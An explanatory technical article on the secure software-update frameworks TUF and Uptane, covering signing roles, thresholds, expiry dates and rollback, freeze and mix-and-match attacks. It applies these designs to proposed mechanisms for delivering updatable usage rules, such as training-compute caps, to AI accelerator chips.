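# Secure Update Frameworks for Distributing Rules to AI Chips: The Update Framework and Uptane

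## How signed updates work and why AI chips might need them

The Update Framework (TUF) and Uptane are designs for delivering software updates to devices through networks that an attacker may partly control. TUF, begun in late 2009, serves software repositories of many kinds, and Uptane adapts it to road vehicles. Both are meant to limit the damage when an attacker steals a signing key or takes over a server, which their designers expected to happen sometimes. They are relevant to AI governance because of several recent proposals to make AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models in data centres, enforce rules about their own use. Some authority could change these rules after the chips had left the factory. New rules would reach the chips through the same kind of channel as software updates, with the same weak points.

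### From the maker to the device

Suppose a chip maker finds a flaw in its accelerators' firmware, the low-level code that starts and manages a chip, and writes version 12 to fix it. Ten thousand of these chips are in other companies' data centres. The file will reach them through servers and cables the maker does not own, so each chip needs a way to check the file regardless of where it came from.

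The maker first computes a *hash* of the file. A hash function is a public algorithm that turns any input into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing even one character of the input changes the value, as TechTarget explains, so the hash can stand in for the whole file. The hash alone doesn't show who made the file, since an attacker who replaces the file can replace the hash too.

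To prove a file's origin, its maker needs a *key pair*, which is two mathematically related numbers: a private key that the maker keeps secret and a public key that anyone may hold. A signing algorithm combines the file's hash with the private key to produce a *digital signature*. Someone who has only the public key can check a signature but cannot feasibly forge one. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government standard, the recipient applies the same hash function to the received data and uses the public key to verify the signature. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature assures the recipient that the claimed signer signed the file and that nobody has modified it since. It does not show that the file is safe, because malicious code can also be validly signed.

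Signed updates are secure only if the chip holds the right public key. The key would offer no protection if it arrived with the update, because an attacker could send a forged update with a matching key. The maker therefore writes its public key into the chip before sale, and the chip accepts that key without further proof. Engineers call a key trusted in this way a *root of trust*. The specification of The Update Framework likewise requires client software to ship with trusted root keys. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that the factory build the public keys of several approvers into AI chips. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states, and their signatures would count towards authorising a new rule.

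Makers often sign a small companion file instead of the firmware itself. This *metadata* can list the hashes of the update files, their version numbers, the keys that may sign them and the metadata's expiration date, as The Update Framework's *Overview* describes. Because the metadata contains the firmware's hash, one signature protects both the metadata and the firmware.

An *online key* is a private key kept on a connected server, which can use it to sign automatically at any hour and within seconds. An *offline key* is kept on a machine or token with no network connection, so a person has to fetch it and use it by hand. This is slower but much safer, because an intruder who breaks into a server remotely can use any keys stored there but cannot reach an offline key. TUF's specification therefore forbids online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install.

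### One key for ten thousand chips

All ten thousand chips hold the same public key, so they will all accept a malicious file that carries one valid signature. The attacker needs only that signature and a way to deliver the file, such as posing as a download server or corrupting the internet's address system. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010), which introduced TUF, found that the update systems of the time had little or no defence once a key was compromised.

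They also pointed out that a device cannot distinguish an attacker who can get arbitrary files signed from one who has the key. Their examples are two 2008 break-ins at makers of the Linux operating system. At Red Hat, an attacker got into a signing system and had it sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. Red Hat believed that the key itself never left its special hardware, but this did not help much because Red Hat had no secure way to withdraw its customers' trust in the signed packages. At Fedora, the intruder reached a server that held the signing key. A passphrase protected the key, but staff typed it on that same server. Fedora then sent out a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which it suspected was compromised.

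Attackers can also use fraud instead of stealing a key. VeriSign, a company that vouches for the identity of key holders, once issued a certificate in Microsoft's name to an impostor. Samuel and colleagues also discuss governments that compel such companies to issue false certificates. A government with jurisdiction over a chip maker could similarly compel it to misuse its signing key.

The standard remedy is a *threshold* rule, under which the device accepts a message only if at least *t* out of *n* distinct keys have signed it, so a thief with fewer than *t* keys cannot forge one. For example, if each key independently has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, a system with one key fails with probability 5%, while a system that requires two keys out of three fails with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The gain shrinks fast if the thefts are not independent, for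 instance because all three keys are on servers with the same unpatched flaw. The device must also count distinct keys rather than signatures, or a thief could meet the threshold by signing repeatedly with one stolen key.

If an update needs signatures from *t* of *n* key holders, any *n* − *t* + 1 of them can block every update by refusing to sign or by losing their keys. That means two holders when two of three must sign, and only one when all must sign. A threshold also doesn't protect against several honest people signing a bad file because it looks good. Samuel and colleagues assumed that the maker's internal processes were secure and left them out of the problem.

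### Genuine signatures on the wrong files

An attacker with no keys still has the maker's old files, and their signatures remain mathematically valid forever. The Update Framework's *Security* page lists several attacks that exploit this, three of which matter most for rules on chips.

In a *rollback attack*, the attacker gets a device to accept an older, validly signed version. Suppose an accelerator runs version 12, which fixes a flaw in version 11. The attacker sends it version 11. The maker signed that version before anyone had found the flaw, so the signature is valid and the chip installs the file, which brings the flaw back. A device can resist this attack by storing the highest version number it has seen and rejecting anything lower.

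A *freeze attack* keeps a device from learning that a newer version exists. Suppose the maker has released version 13, but each time a chip checks for updates, an attacker on the network replays an old signed reply that names version 12 as the latest. The version number has not gone down, so the rollback check passes. Expiry dates help the chip detect the attack. If the signed reply is valid for only a week, the chip can tell after a week that something is wrong, though it still cannot fetch version 13. TUF's specification states that an attacker who controls the connection can always block updates, and it guarantees only that the device will detect the failure.

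In a *mix-and-match attack*, the attacker gets a chip to run authentic files that the maker never published together. Suppose the maker publishes firmware in pairs, one file for the main processor and one for the network controller, and a new pair moves a security check from the main processor's file to the controller's. If the attacker delivers the new processor file but withholds the new controller file, the chip runs without the check. A signed list of which versions belong together prevents this. TUF assigns such lists, expiry dates and approvals to separate sets of keys.

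### What a rule update would change

A *rule update* is a signed message that changes what an AI accelerator permits, reports or blocks. An ordinary firmware update fixes the chip for its owner, but a rule update may restrict what the owner can do with it.

The fullest proposal is *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). It would seal each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, a small auxiliary chip that checks the accelerator's work against the current rules. Those rules could require signatures from several parties. One of the simplest rules caps training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The guarantee processor would block any operation that took a training run past the limit.

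A cap on training compute is hard to write because a developer could stop at the limit, save the half-trained model and load it as the start of a "new" run. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP as an example. They suggest making large imports of unexplained data wait three months, so that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months. A rule update might lower the cap, lengthen the wait or close an unforeseen loophole.

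CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes limiting cluster size by letting each chip exchange data at high speed with only a certain number of others. Training a frontier model takes many chips working together, so the limit would hinder that training but still let buyers run smaller jobs. The exporter could update the limit's technical parameters after sale.

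AI chips might need updatable rules because the right limit changes over time. CNAS points out that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a given dangerous capability needs less hardware every year, and that adjustable parameters avoid tying a whole generation of hardware to one approach. Chips also stay in use for a long time. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that an old generation remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. A rule fixed at the factory would have to hold for years against developers with every reason to search for loopholes, and no one could correct mistakes in it. These seem like strong reasons to make rules updatable. However, a stolen key could then be used to loosen them, which is impossible with fixed rules, so the security of every rule would depend partly on the security of the update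 channel.

Little of this exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, lists hardware-enforced licences, off-switches and the guarantee processor's verifiable claims among those that still need research and development. Legislators have started with chip location, which is an easier problem. The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require ways to verify where exported AI chips are. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill. Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had privately told him the measures were feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting.

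### Three harms from a captured channel

Someone who took control of the update channel could loosen the rules without others noticing. With enough stolen keys, an attacker could raise the compute cap on one group of chips while everyone else went on obeying the old one. Legitimate key holders could do the same. Aarne and Petrie imagine that all approvers sign a stricter rule, and that a few of them then secretly sign an extension of the previous one for their own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer rule existed. This would be a freeze attack by insiders, and the other parties would keep following an agreement that no longer held.

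An attacker or an approver could also use the channel to *lock chips*. A forged rule might make chips refuse all work, or an approver might withhold a signature that chips need to keep running. Aarne and Petrie worry about an approver that has found a way around the mechanism on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for anyone else's. Nvidia's August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects to kill switches in general, calling them single points of failure and comparing them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The post is aimed at hidden, hard-wired controls rather than published rules that need several signatures, but a rule channel that depended on one key would be the kind of single point of failure Nvidia describes.

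Finally, someone could use the channel to *single out one customer*. They could send that customer a different file, which customers could detect by comparing files. They could also send everyone the same file with a rule that hurts only one customer. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that throttles a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. Comparing files would not expose this, because every customer would have the same validly signed file.

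All three harms stem from a conflict that ordinary software updates mostly lack. People who own a phone generally want its security fixes, but the *operator* of an accelerator, the party that owns or runs it, may lose a great deal of money or military advantage from a new rule. Petrie and Aarne observe that operators could simply not install it. The person carrying out a rollback or freeze attack may therefore own the building, the network cable and the chip. Operators also have reasons to be suspicious. In 2025 China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of building kill switches and tracking into its accelerators, as heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reported, and Nvidia denied it. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, places authority over licensed chips in the key that signs the licences, and an operator who shares that view will want to know who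 holds the key.

Preventing chip operators from avoiding new rules can give more power to whoever signs the updates. Petrie and colleagues note that an owner can block any "stop" message on its way to a chip, so the only reliable remote control is a permission that expires unless someone renews it. An operator then can't avoid new rules by blocking messages, but whoever signs the renewals can shut down the chips by not renewing the permission.

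## The Update Framework: separate roles, thresholds and expiry dates

The Update Framework (TUF) divides the authority to sign updates among four roles, each with its own keys, and puts an expiry date on every file they sign. Someone who steals one role's keys gets only part of that authority. The design grew out of an updater for the anonymity network Tor and a study of how Linux systems fetched their software.

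### From Tor's updater to a general framework

By 2009 a full installation of Tor could contain five or more programs, and the Tor Project wanted to keep them all up to date on users' computers. It signed every package, but few people checked the signatures. Mathewson (2009), a Tor developer, reported that OS X users seemed to be the most careful, and only about 7% of them downloaded the signature files. Mathewson and others at Tor therefore wrote Thandy, an updater that checked signatures automatically.

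An early draft of Thandy's design, *Glider*, dates from September 2008 and has several features that TUF kept. The program shipped with a few root keys, and a threshold of these had to sign the list of all other keys and what each could sign. An online key signed a fresh timestamp every 15 minutes, and users' computers would accept a timestamp up to six hours old. The design assumed an attacker who ran some of the download servers and perhaps the main one. According to Mathewson, such an attacker could at worst block updates, and users could detect that.

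In the same year, *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. All ten were open to freeze attacks and to *endless data attacks*, in which a server answers a request with a file that goes on until it fills the disk or memory. The attacker needs no keys for this, only a *mirror*, a server that passes on copies of the official files. The researchers used false credentials to apply for official mirrors of five Linux distributions and obtained all five.

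Samuel and Cappos then joined Mathewson and Roger Dingledine of the Tor Project to write the 2010 paper that introduced TUF. In it, they identify three things that an update system must authenticate. The first is the *content* of an update, since a device that doesn't check it may install malware. The second is *timeliness*, because an attacker can freeze a device on an old version if the device can't verify that its information about updates is recent. The third is the *repository state*, the set of files on offer at a given moment, because an attacker could otherwise mix files from different dates.

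Samuel and colleagues compared 16 set-ups of existing updaters, including those of Fedora, Ubuntu, Google and Firefox. All had some protection for content, but those that relied on signed files required only one key's signature. None used signed files to show that update information was recent, and four had no protection for timeliness at all. One version of Google's updater for Windows used a special protocol that could show an answer was fresh even over an insecure connection. The other eleven had protection for timeliness only if they used a secure connection to the server. The key for that connection had to sit unencrypted in the memory of a public web server, where an intruder could steal it. The tools for installing Python, Perl, PHP and Ruby libraries authenticated nothing.

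The paper defines the risk from a key as the probability of its theft multiplied by the damage the theft would cause. Nobody can measure either number well, but a maker can influence both. A key that signs something every day has to be on a server, so it should have little power. A key that can replace all the others may need to sign only once every several years, so its holder can lock it in a safe. TUF's four roles follow from this reasoning.

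### The four roles

| Role | What its metadata lists | When it signs | Where its keys should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and threshold of every role, including root itself | Rarely; the file may be valid for years | Offline, with several holders |
| Targets | The size and hashes of each update file | At each release | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version number of every targets file | Whenever a targets file changes | Offline, though many makers put them online |
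| Timestamp | The version, size and hash of the current snapshot file | Automatically, at short intervals | Online |

The 2010 paper calls the snapshot role "release". An additional, optional role signs a list of mirrors, but it matters little for security because devices do not need to trust mirrors.

Suppose the chip maker is releasing firmware version 13. The people who hold the targets keys sign a new targets file, say number 41, which contains the firmware's hash. The snapshot key then signs a file listing number 41 as the current targets file, and the timestamp key signs a small file containing the hash of that snapshot. If nothing has changed by the next day, the server signs another timestamp with the same hash and a later expiry date. TUF treats the update file as opaque, so it could hold firmware or, on an AI accelerator, a new cap on training compute.

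The Update Framework uses a separate timestamp file whose main content is the hash of the snapshot file. The framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that devices download the timestamp very often, so it should be small, while the snapshot grows as more parties sign targets files. The separation also improves security. Thandy's timestamp file listed the hashes of all the other metadata directly, so a thief who stole its one online key could offer devices a mixture of signed files from different dates, as Samuel (2010) pointed out to Thandy's developers in *RFC/proposal for Thandy changes*. With a separate snapshot role, the thief would also need to steal the snapshot key, which can be kept offline.

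Samuel and colleagues considered one key each sufficient for the timestamp and snapshot roles. They recommended thresholds for root and targets, even if only two out of two keys. They also suggested generating the keys with different software, because faulty key generators have more than once produced keys that attackers could work out. But they advised against having too many keys, because a small organisation would probably store them all together, where an intruder could take them as easily as a single key.

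The manual for Repository Service for TUF, a program that runs TUF repositories, gives similar, more recent guidance. Its *Signing Keys* section describes an organisation with five offline root keys, any two of which can authorise a change. All five holders take part in the ceremony that sets up the service. The program's first stable release lets root holders sign with small hardware tokens and can use online keys held in a cloud service (de Araujo 2025, *RSTUF v1.0.0 Release*).

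A threshold protects files only if the software enforces a sensible minimum. Some versions of go-tuf, a Go implementation of TUF, accepted a threshold of zero, so a file needed no valid signatures. MITRE's *CVE-2026-23992* (2026) records that a compromised or badly configured repository could effectively disable signature checking by setting this value. Cappos and Pühringer's *Update TUF threshold information and editor details* (2026) amended the specification to require a threshold of at least one.

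### Delegating authority and replacing keys

The targets role can *delegate* part of its authority. Its holders add the other party's public keys to the targets file, along with a threshold and a pattern for the file names those keys may cover. A chip maker could, for example, let the supplier of its network controllers sign only files in a folder called "network". The supplier could delegate further, but the device checks the file name against every pattern in the chain, so nobody can pass on more authority than they received. If two delegations overlap, the device gives priority to the one listed first. The maker can end a delegation by signing a new targets file that leaves it out.

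With delegation, either party's signature is enough for the files concerned, so Samuel and colleagues distinguish it from shared responsibility, in which both must sign. The maker could still sign network firmware itself, and someone who stole the supplier's keys could forge that firmware without the maker's targets keys. Delegation would limit the damage from such a theft to the network firmware.

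A prototype for PyPI, Python's public library collection, tested delegation on a large scale. Each of more than 8,000 libraries had its own delegated role, so a developer could sign only their own work. The snapshot file had to list all of these roles and grew to about 1.5 MB. Compression reduced it to 460 KB, close to the 446 KB that Python's existing, unprotected tool already downloaded on each run. However, devices would have to fetch the file often because it changed whenever any developer released a new version.

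The root holders replace the keys of the targets, snapshot or timestamp role by signing a new root file that lists the new keys. Fedora had no such mechanism in 2008, when it had to sign a replacement key with the key it suspected had been compromised.

Replacing root keys is harder, because there is no higher key to sign the change. The Update Framework's specification requires a new root file to carry enough signatures from the keys in the previous root file and enough from the keys in the new one. If the old file has a threshold of two and the new one a threshold of three, at least two old keys and at least three new keys must sign. A key in both files counts towards both thresholds. The old keys' signatures show that the people previously in charge approved the change, and the new keys' signatures prove that somebody holds those keys. Without the new keys' signatures, a mistake in the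 list could leave every device trusting keys that nobody could use.

Devices make these changes one at a time. If a chip has spent three years in a warehouse with root file 4 and the current file is number 9, it must fetch files 5 to 9 and verify each against the one before. The maker therefore has to keep every old root file available. The files in between can have expired, because the chip checks only the last one's expiry date.

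Retired root keys therefore remain dangerous. The chip from the warehouse still trusts the keys in file 4, so it would accept a false file 5 signed by a thief who had enough of those keys, even if the maker had replaced them years before. A prudent maker would destroy old root keys, or guard them for as long as any device might still rely on them.

If thieves hold fewer root keys than the threshold, the remaining holders can replace the stolen ones in the normal way. If thieves hold enough keys to meet the threshold, TUF has no remedy, and the maker must deliver new root keys by some other route. In that case, the specification advises assuming that the attackers have already installed malware on the affected machines.

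### What the device checks

At the start of each update, the device records the time and loads the root file it already trusts. It uses the recorded time for every expiry check in that update. It then processes the metadata in the order the specification prescribes.

1. The device looks for the next root file and checks that enough old and new keys have signed it. This stops an attacker from naming their own keys and then installing arbitrary software. The file's number must be exactly one higher than the last, which prevents a rollback to older keys. When there are no more root files to fetch, the device checks whether the latest has expired, which would suggest a freeze attack.
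2. It downloads the timestamp file, up to a fixed size limit that blocks endless data attacks. It verifies the signatures against the keys in the root file, again to stop arbitrary software. The version numbers of the timestamp and of the snapshot it lists must not have gone down, which would indicate a rollback attack. An expired timestamp again suggests a freeze.
3. It downloads the snapshot file and compares its hash and version number with those in the timestamp, which prevents a mix-and-match attack. After verifying the signatures, it checks that every targets file in the previous snapshot is still listed and that none has a lower version number. These comparisons stop rollback attacks on individual targets files. The device then checks the expiry date, to catch a freeze.
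4. It downloads the targets file and compares it with the snapshot in the same way, against mix-and-match attacks. It also checks the signatures and the expiry date. If the update it wants is not listed there, it searches the delegated roles in order.
5. It downloads the update itself, reading no more bytes than the targets file specifies, and compares the hashes. This stops endless data attacks and the substitution of a different file. TUF then hands the update to whatever program installs it.

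The Update Framework also guards against *fast-forward attacks*. An intruder with the online keys could publish a snapshot numbered two billion. After the maker recovered the server, devices would reject its genuine snapshot, number 89, as a rollback. To prevent this, a device that finds new timestamp or snapshot keys in the root file deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, which contain the inflated numbers.

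A programmer who follows the order of the timestamp checks literally can leave devices open to attack. Before checking whether a new timestamp has expired, the device compares its version number with that of the stored one. If they match, nothing has changed, so the device stops without reporting an error. An attacker could therefore replay the same old timestamp forever, and the device would never notice that it had expired. The specification also has a general rule that devices must not trust an expired file, but this prevents the attack only if the programmer applies the rule to the stored timestamp as well.

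When a check fails, TUF reports the problem and leaves the response to the software that uses it, which can warn someone, keep running the old version or stop.

### What a thief can do with each role's keys

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do after stealing the keys of one or more roles. They assumed the attacker had enough keys to meet the threshold for each of those roles and could answer the device's requests.

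| Stolen keys | Install a malicious update? | Hide an update? | Mix files from different dates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp and targets | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
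| Snapshot and targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "No" in the column for hiding an update does not count the short period during which anyone can replay the last timestamp. Root is the only role whose keys alone are enough for a malicious update, because a thief can use them to appoint new keys for all the other roles. Someone who has only the targets keys can sign a file listing malware, but devices reject that file because its hash does not match the one in the genuine snapshot.

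For an attacker without the root keys, the targets keys are often the only serious obstacle to installing malware, even though the snapshot and timestamp keys are also needed. Makers have to sign a new snapshot whenever any targets file changes, and many automate this because fetching an offline key each time is a nuisance. If the snapshot and timestamp keys are on the same server, an intruder who breaks into it gets both. The intruder can then hide updates and mix old files, but still can't install malware without the targets keys. The paper acknowledges that, with automated signing, the targets role may have "essentially full responsibility" for the content of updates.

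A thief who has the targets keys and can upload files might not have to break into that server. If the server signs a snapshot for every correctly signed targets file it receives, the thief can get genuine snapshot and timestamp signatures on a malicious release by uploading it.

A later change to TUF also weakens the protection in the table. In the 2010 design, the snapshot always contained the hash of each targets file. The current specification requires only version numbers and makes the hashes optional to save space. If a repository omits them, a thief who has the targets keys and controls the device's connection could sign a malicious targets file with the same version number as the real one and send it instead. The device would accept the file because its version number would match and its signatures would be valid, so the thief would not need to steal the snapshot or timestamp keys.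 Makers who want the three obstacles that the paper describes should therefore include the hashes.

Details of the signing format can matter too. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has a TUF-based design called *tool release metadata* that keeps the snapshot and timestamp keys online and the targets key offline. Computers can store a letter such as "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The design's signing procedure first converts text to a standard form, so the two versions have the same signature and look the same, even though they are different data. An intruder with the online keys could therefore change how the text of a targets file is stored without invalidating its signature, then sign a new snapshot to match. In November 2026 the maintainers decided that devices must reject any text that is not already in the standard form.

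### How long a thief can hide an update

Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can keep a device on an old version. Suppose timestamps are valid for 1 day, snapshots for 7 days, targets files for 90 days and root files for 1 year. The maker renews all four existing files just before noon on 1 March, then publishes firmware version 13 at noon. An attacker controls one data centre's connection and wants the chips there to keep treating version 12 as the latest.

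An attacker who has stolen no keys can only replay the last timestamp from before the release. That timestamp expires at noon on 2 March, and the chips then report a problem.

Someone who steals the timestamp key can sign new timestamps every day, each containing the hash of the old snapshot. But the thief cannot renew the snapshot itself, which expires on 8 March, and so can hide the update for at most 7 days. If the maker had last signed the old snapshot five days before the release, the maximum would be 2 days, because the snapshot would have had only 2 days left before it expired.

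If the thief has the snapshot key as well, the old snapshot's expiry date no longer helps. The thief signs new snapshots that list the old targets file, and new timestamps to go with them. This works until the targets file expires on 30 May, after 90 days. An old root file could end it sooner: if the root file had only 30 days left on 1 March, the chips would detect a problem after 30 days. In general,

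longest concealment = the shortest time left on any old file that the thief cannot re-sign.

The maker can end the attack early by discovering the theft and replacing the keys, but only on devices that receive the new root file. In this example, the attacker controls the chips' connection and can withhold that file, so the chips go on trusting the stolen keys. The Update Framework's specification acknowledges this and relies on the expiry dates to limit the damage. That limit also depends on the device's clock. Samuel and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change the time on a device may be able to freeze the device, since it can no longer tell that a file has expired.

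The *Glider* draft shows why every file needs an expiry date. The draft set a six-hour limit on timestamps, much stricter than the limits in this example, but set no expiry dates for the other files. Anyone who stole the timestamp key could have kept signing new timestamps for an old release indefinitely.

Shorter validity periods would reduce the 90 days, but would require using the offline keys more often, and each use gives a thief another chance to steal them. If targets files were valid for only a week, their keyholders would have to fetch the keys every week, even when there was nothing to release. Samuel and colleagues suggest matching the validity of a targets file to the expected time until the next release. They prefer a much longer period for root, several years in some projects, partly to avoid using its keys often. A longer period also helps devices that have been switched off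 for a long time, because they cannot tell a genuine root file from a replayed one if both have expired.

Expiry dates can cause failures of their own. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post from Sigstore, which helps open-source developers sign their software, calls the timestamp the most controversial part of TUF. If devices stop working when the timestamp expires, an attacker can disable them by cutting their connection, and a breakdown of the maker's signing server can disable them too. If they only show a warning, users may ignore it. The post recommends renewing timestamps two or three times as often as necessary, and it advises most volunteer projects not to use them. That advice seems sensible for volunteers with few resources. It has less force for a chip maker that can keep staff on call around the clock, but the maker would still have to decide what its chips should do when a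 timestamp expires.

### What TUF does not cover

These checks all apply after the maker has decided to release a file, because Samuel and colleagues explicitly assumed that the maker's internal processes were secure. If an intruder adds malicious code before the targets keyholders sign, as happened at SolarWinds, the targets file will contain the malicious version's hash and every check will pass.

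Thandy's *Glider* draft suggests a way to stop an attacker with one packager's key from slipping in a malicious file. If anyone could rebuild a program from its source code and get exactly the same file, several people could each build it and sign only if their results matched. The draft adds that this would not help if the attacker had altered the source code, since everyone would build the same malicious program.

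A separate system called in-toto checks that an authorised party carried out each step in producing the software before release. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes the two systems as complementary: in-toto attests to how a file was built, and TUF protects its distribution from a single repository. A device can use TUF with several repositories, but the specification keeps their keys and files entirely separate. If one repository offers a file that another does not, the device's own software has to handle the difference.

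## Uptane: two repositories for a fleet of vehicles

Uptane adapts TUF to road vehicles by dividing a carmaker's software repository in two. The *Image repository* lists every file the carmaker has approved, and the *Director repository* specifies which of those files each vehicle should install. The computer that fetches a vehicle's updates accepts a file only if both repositories list it. Three US research institutions developed Uptane with funding from the Department of Homeland Security. *Securing Software Updates for Automotives Using Uptane* (Kuppusamy, DeLong and Cappos, 2017) reports that the carmakers and suppliers behind 78% of the vehicles on US roads helped design it.

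### Why TUF alone does not suit a car

A modern car contains many small computers called *electronic control units* (ECUs), which run parts such as the engine, the brakes and the door locks. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced the design, explains that the carmaker chooses the ECUs, but suppliers usually build them and maintain their software, and may buy parts of that software from other companies. A carmaker may therefore have no access to the source code of software it sends to its customers' cars.

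Many ECUs are weak computers. The one that tightens a seat belt in a crash has a slow processor, little memory and no connection outside the car, while the one behind the entertainment screen may have a fast processor and a mobile connection. Some ECUs are on an internal network that carries at most 20 kilobits per second, so a 1 MB file takes nearly seven minutes to reach them. TUF is designed for devices that can easily download and check several signed files, such as phones, laptops and servers.

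Two cars of the same model may also need different software, for instance because one owner has paid for extra features. Advanced Telematic Systems' *Secure Over-the-Air Updates Designed for the Automotive Industry* (2017), a supplier's presentation, gives the example of a test vehicle and a military vehicle of the same make and model. The right update also depends on what each car already has installed, which the carmaker may not know. Cars can be out of contact for long periods and miss several updates, or run out of power halfway through one.

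Genuine files can be dangerous in the wrong combination, because a car may fail if its ECUs can't work together. The 2016 paper by Kuppusamy and colleagues describes several ways this could happen. An attacker on the car's internal network could block an update for some of the ECUs, or give different ECUs files from different releases. Neither attack requires signing keys. Someone who has stolen the carmaker's keys could also sign a combination that the carmaker never approved.

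Carmakers still have good reasons to want remote updates. In 2015, security researchers remotely took control of a Jeep's steering, transmission and brakes. Chrysler, the manufacturer, recalled 1.4 million vehicles and mailed every affected owner a USB stick with the corrected software. In their 2018 magazine article *Uptane*, Kuppusamy, DeLong and Cappos presume that Chrysler could not send the update directly to the cars, although the cars were connected to a mobile network.

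### Online keys or offline keys

The 2017 article by Kuppusamy and colleagues describes a tradeoff for carmakers with only one repository. If the signing key is online, the repository can check what a car has installed, choose the right files and sign instructions for that car within seconds. But anyone who breaks into the repository can use the same key to sign malware for every car. Storing the key in special hardware would not prevent this, as the Red Hat break-in showed.

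An offline key would be safe from the intruder, but the carmaker's staff can't fetch it every time a car asks for updates. Kuppusamy and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that signing instructions in advance for every state a car could be in would work only if there were few such states. A car with 50 ECUs, each running one of three versions, has 3⁵⁰ possible states, or about 7 × 10²³.

Uptane uses offline keys to sign the statement that a file is genuine, which is the same for all cars and rarely changes. It uses online keys to sign the statement that a particular car should install the file now.

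| | Image repository | Director repository |
|---|---|---|
| What it lists | All approved files for all ECUs | The files one vehicle should install |
| Who signs the targets file | People, with offline keys | An automated process, with an online key |
| When it changes | Perhaps every two weeks or every month | At each request from a vehicle |
| Do all vehicles get the same metadata? | Yes | Generally not |
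| Can suppliers sign? | Yes, by delegation | No |

Both repositories have TUF's four roles, and both should keep their root keys offline. The 2016 paper described a single repository with an added online "director" role. By 2017 the designers had moved that role to its own repository. The Director does more complicated work than the Image repository, so it is more likely to have a flaw that an attacker can exploit remotely. Because the repositories are separate, an intruder who gets into the Director has to break into a second system to reach the Image repository.

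### A brake update from the supplier to the car

Suppose a supplier has fixed a fault in the software for an SUV's brake controller and wants to replace version 6 with version 7. One ECU in the car, the *Primary*, fetches updates for the others, including the brake controller, which is a *Secondary*. Uptane's standard specifies what each does.

The supplier first uses its offline keys to sign a targets file that lists the name, length and hashes of version 7. This file should also contain a *hardware identifier*, which identifies the ECU models that can run the software, and a *release counter*, a number that rises with new versions. The supplier sends everything to the carmaker. Uptane's deployment guide, a companion to the standard, recommends that the carmaker confirm the hashes by a separate route, such as a video call with someone it knows at the supplier.

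The carmaker then adds version 7 to the Image repository, with a new snapshot and timestamp. It also records version 7's dependencies on and conflicts with other software in the Director's database. The guide advises the carmaker to have the Director install the update on a few reserved test vehicles before offering it to customers.

Each ECU in a customer's car signs a *version report* with its own key. The report gives the ECU's serial number, the name and hashes of its installed software, the latest time it knows and any attack it has detected. It also contains a number that changes with every report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The Primary collects these reports into a *vehicle version manifest*, adds the vehicle's identifier, signs the manifest and sends it to the Director.

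The Director looks up the car in its database. It checks that the manifest covers every ECU on record and that the signatures match the recorded keys. The manifest shows that the brake controller has version 6, so the Director works out whether version 7 is compatible with everything else in the car. If it is, the Director signs new targets, snapshot and timestamp files for this one vehicle. The targets file pairs the brake controller's serial number with the name, length and hashes of version 7.

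The Primary gets the current time and checks the Director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files much as a TUF device would. It also checks that the targets file contains no delegations, lists no ECU twice and names only ECUs that are in the car. Next it checks the Image repository's four files and follows the delegation to the supplier's targets file. The two repositories must give the same name, length and hashes for version 7, and the same hardware identifier and release counter if the carmaker uses them. The release counter must not have gone down. If everything matches, the Primary downloads the software, verifies its hashes and passes it to the brake controller with the metadata.

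The brake controller then repeats these checks on its own copies of the metadata, in case an attacker controls the Primary. It confirms that the hardware identifier is its own, verifies the software's hashes and installs version 7 at a safe time, such as when the car is parked. If it has enough storage, it keeps version 6 until it has checked version 7. An ECU with room for only one version has to overwrite its working software before checking the new version, so an attacker on the internal network could leave it with random data.

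Finally, the brake controller signs a new version report, which records any failed check. The Primary includes this report in its next manifest, so the Director can detect that a car has installed only part of an update, though it can't prevent this. However, an attacker who has an ECU's key can sign false reports. The deployment guide allows carmakers to use symmetric ECU keys, which are faster but require the carmaker to keep a copy of every key. If an attacker broke into the server that stores these copies, the carmaker might have to replace the keys in every vehicle.

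Reports also help when a connection fails. If the Director sends a car a second set of updates and gets no manifest back, some ECUs may still have software from the first set, so the guide says the Director should not send a third set that conflicts with the first. Uptane does not guarantee that either all of a car's ECUs install their updates or none do. The guide leaves that guarantee to carmakers and suppliers, who already have their own methods, and suggests others, such as a limited number of retries.

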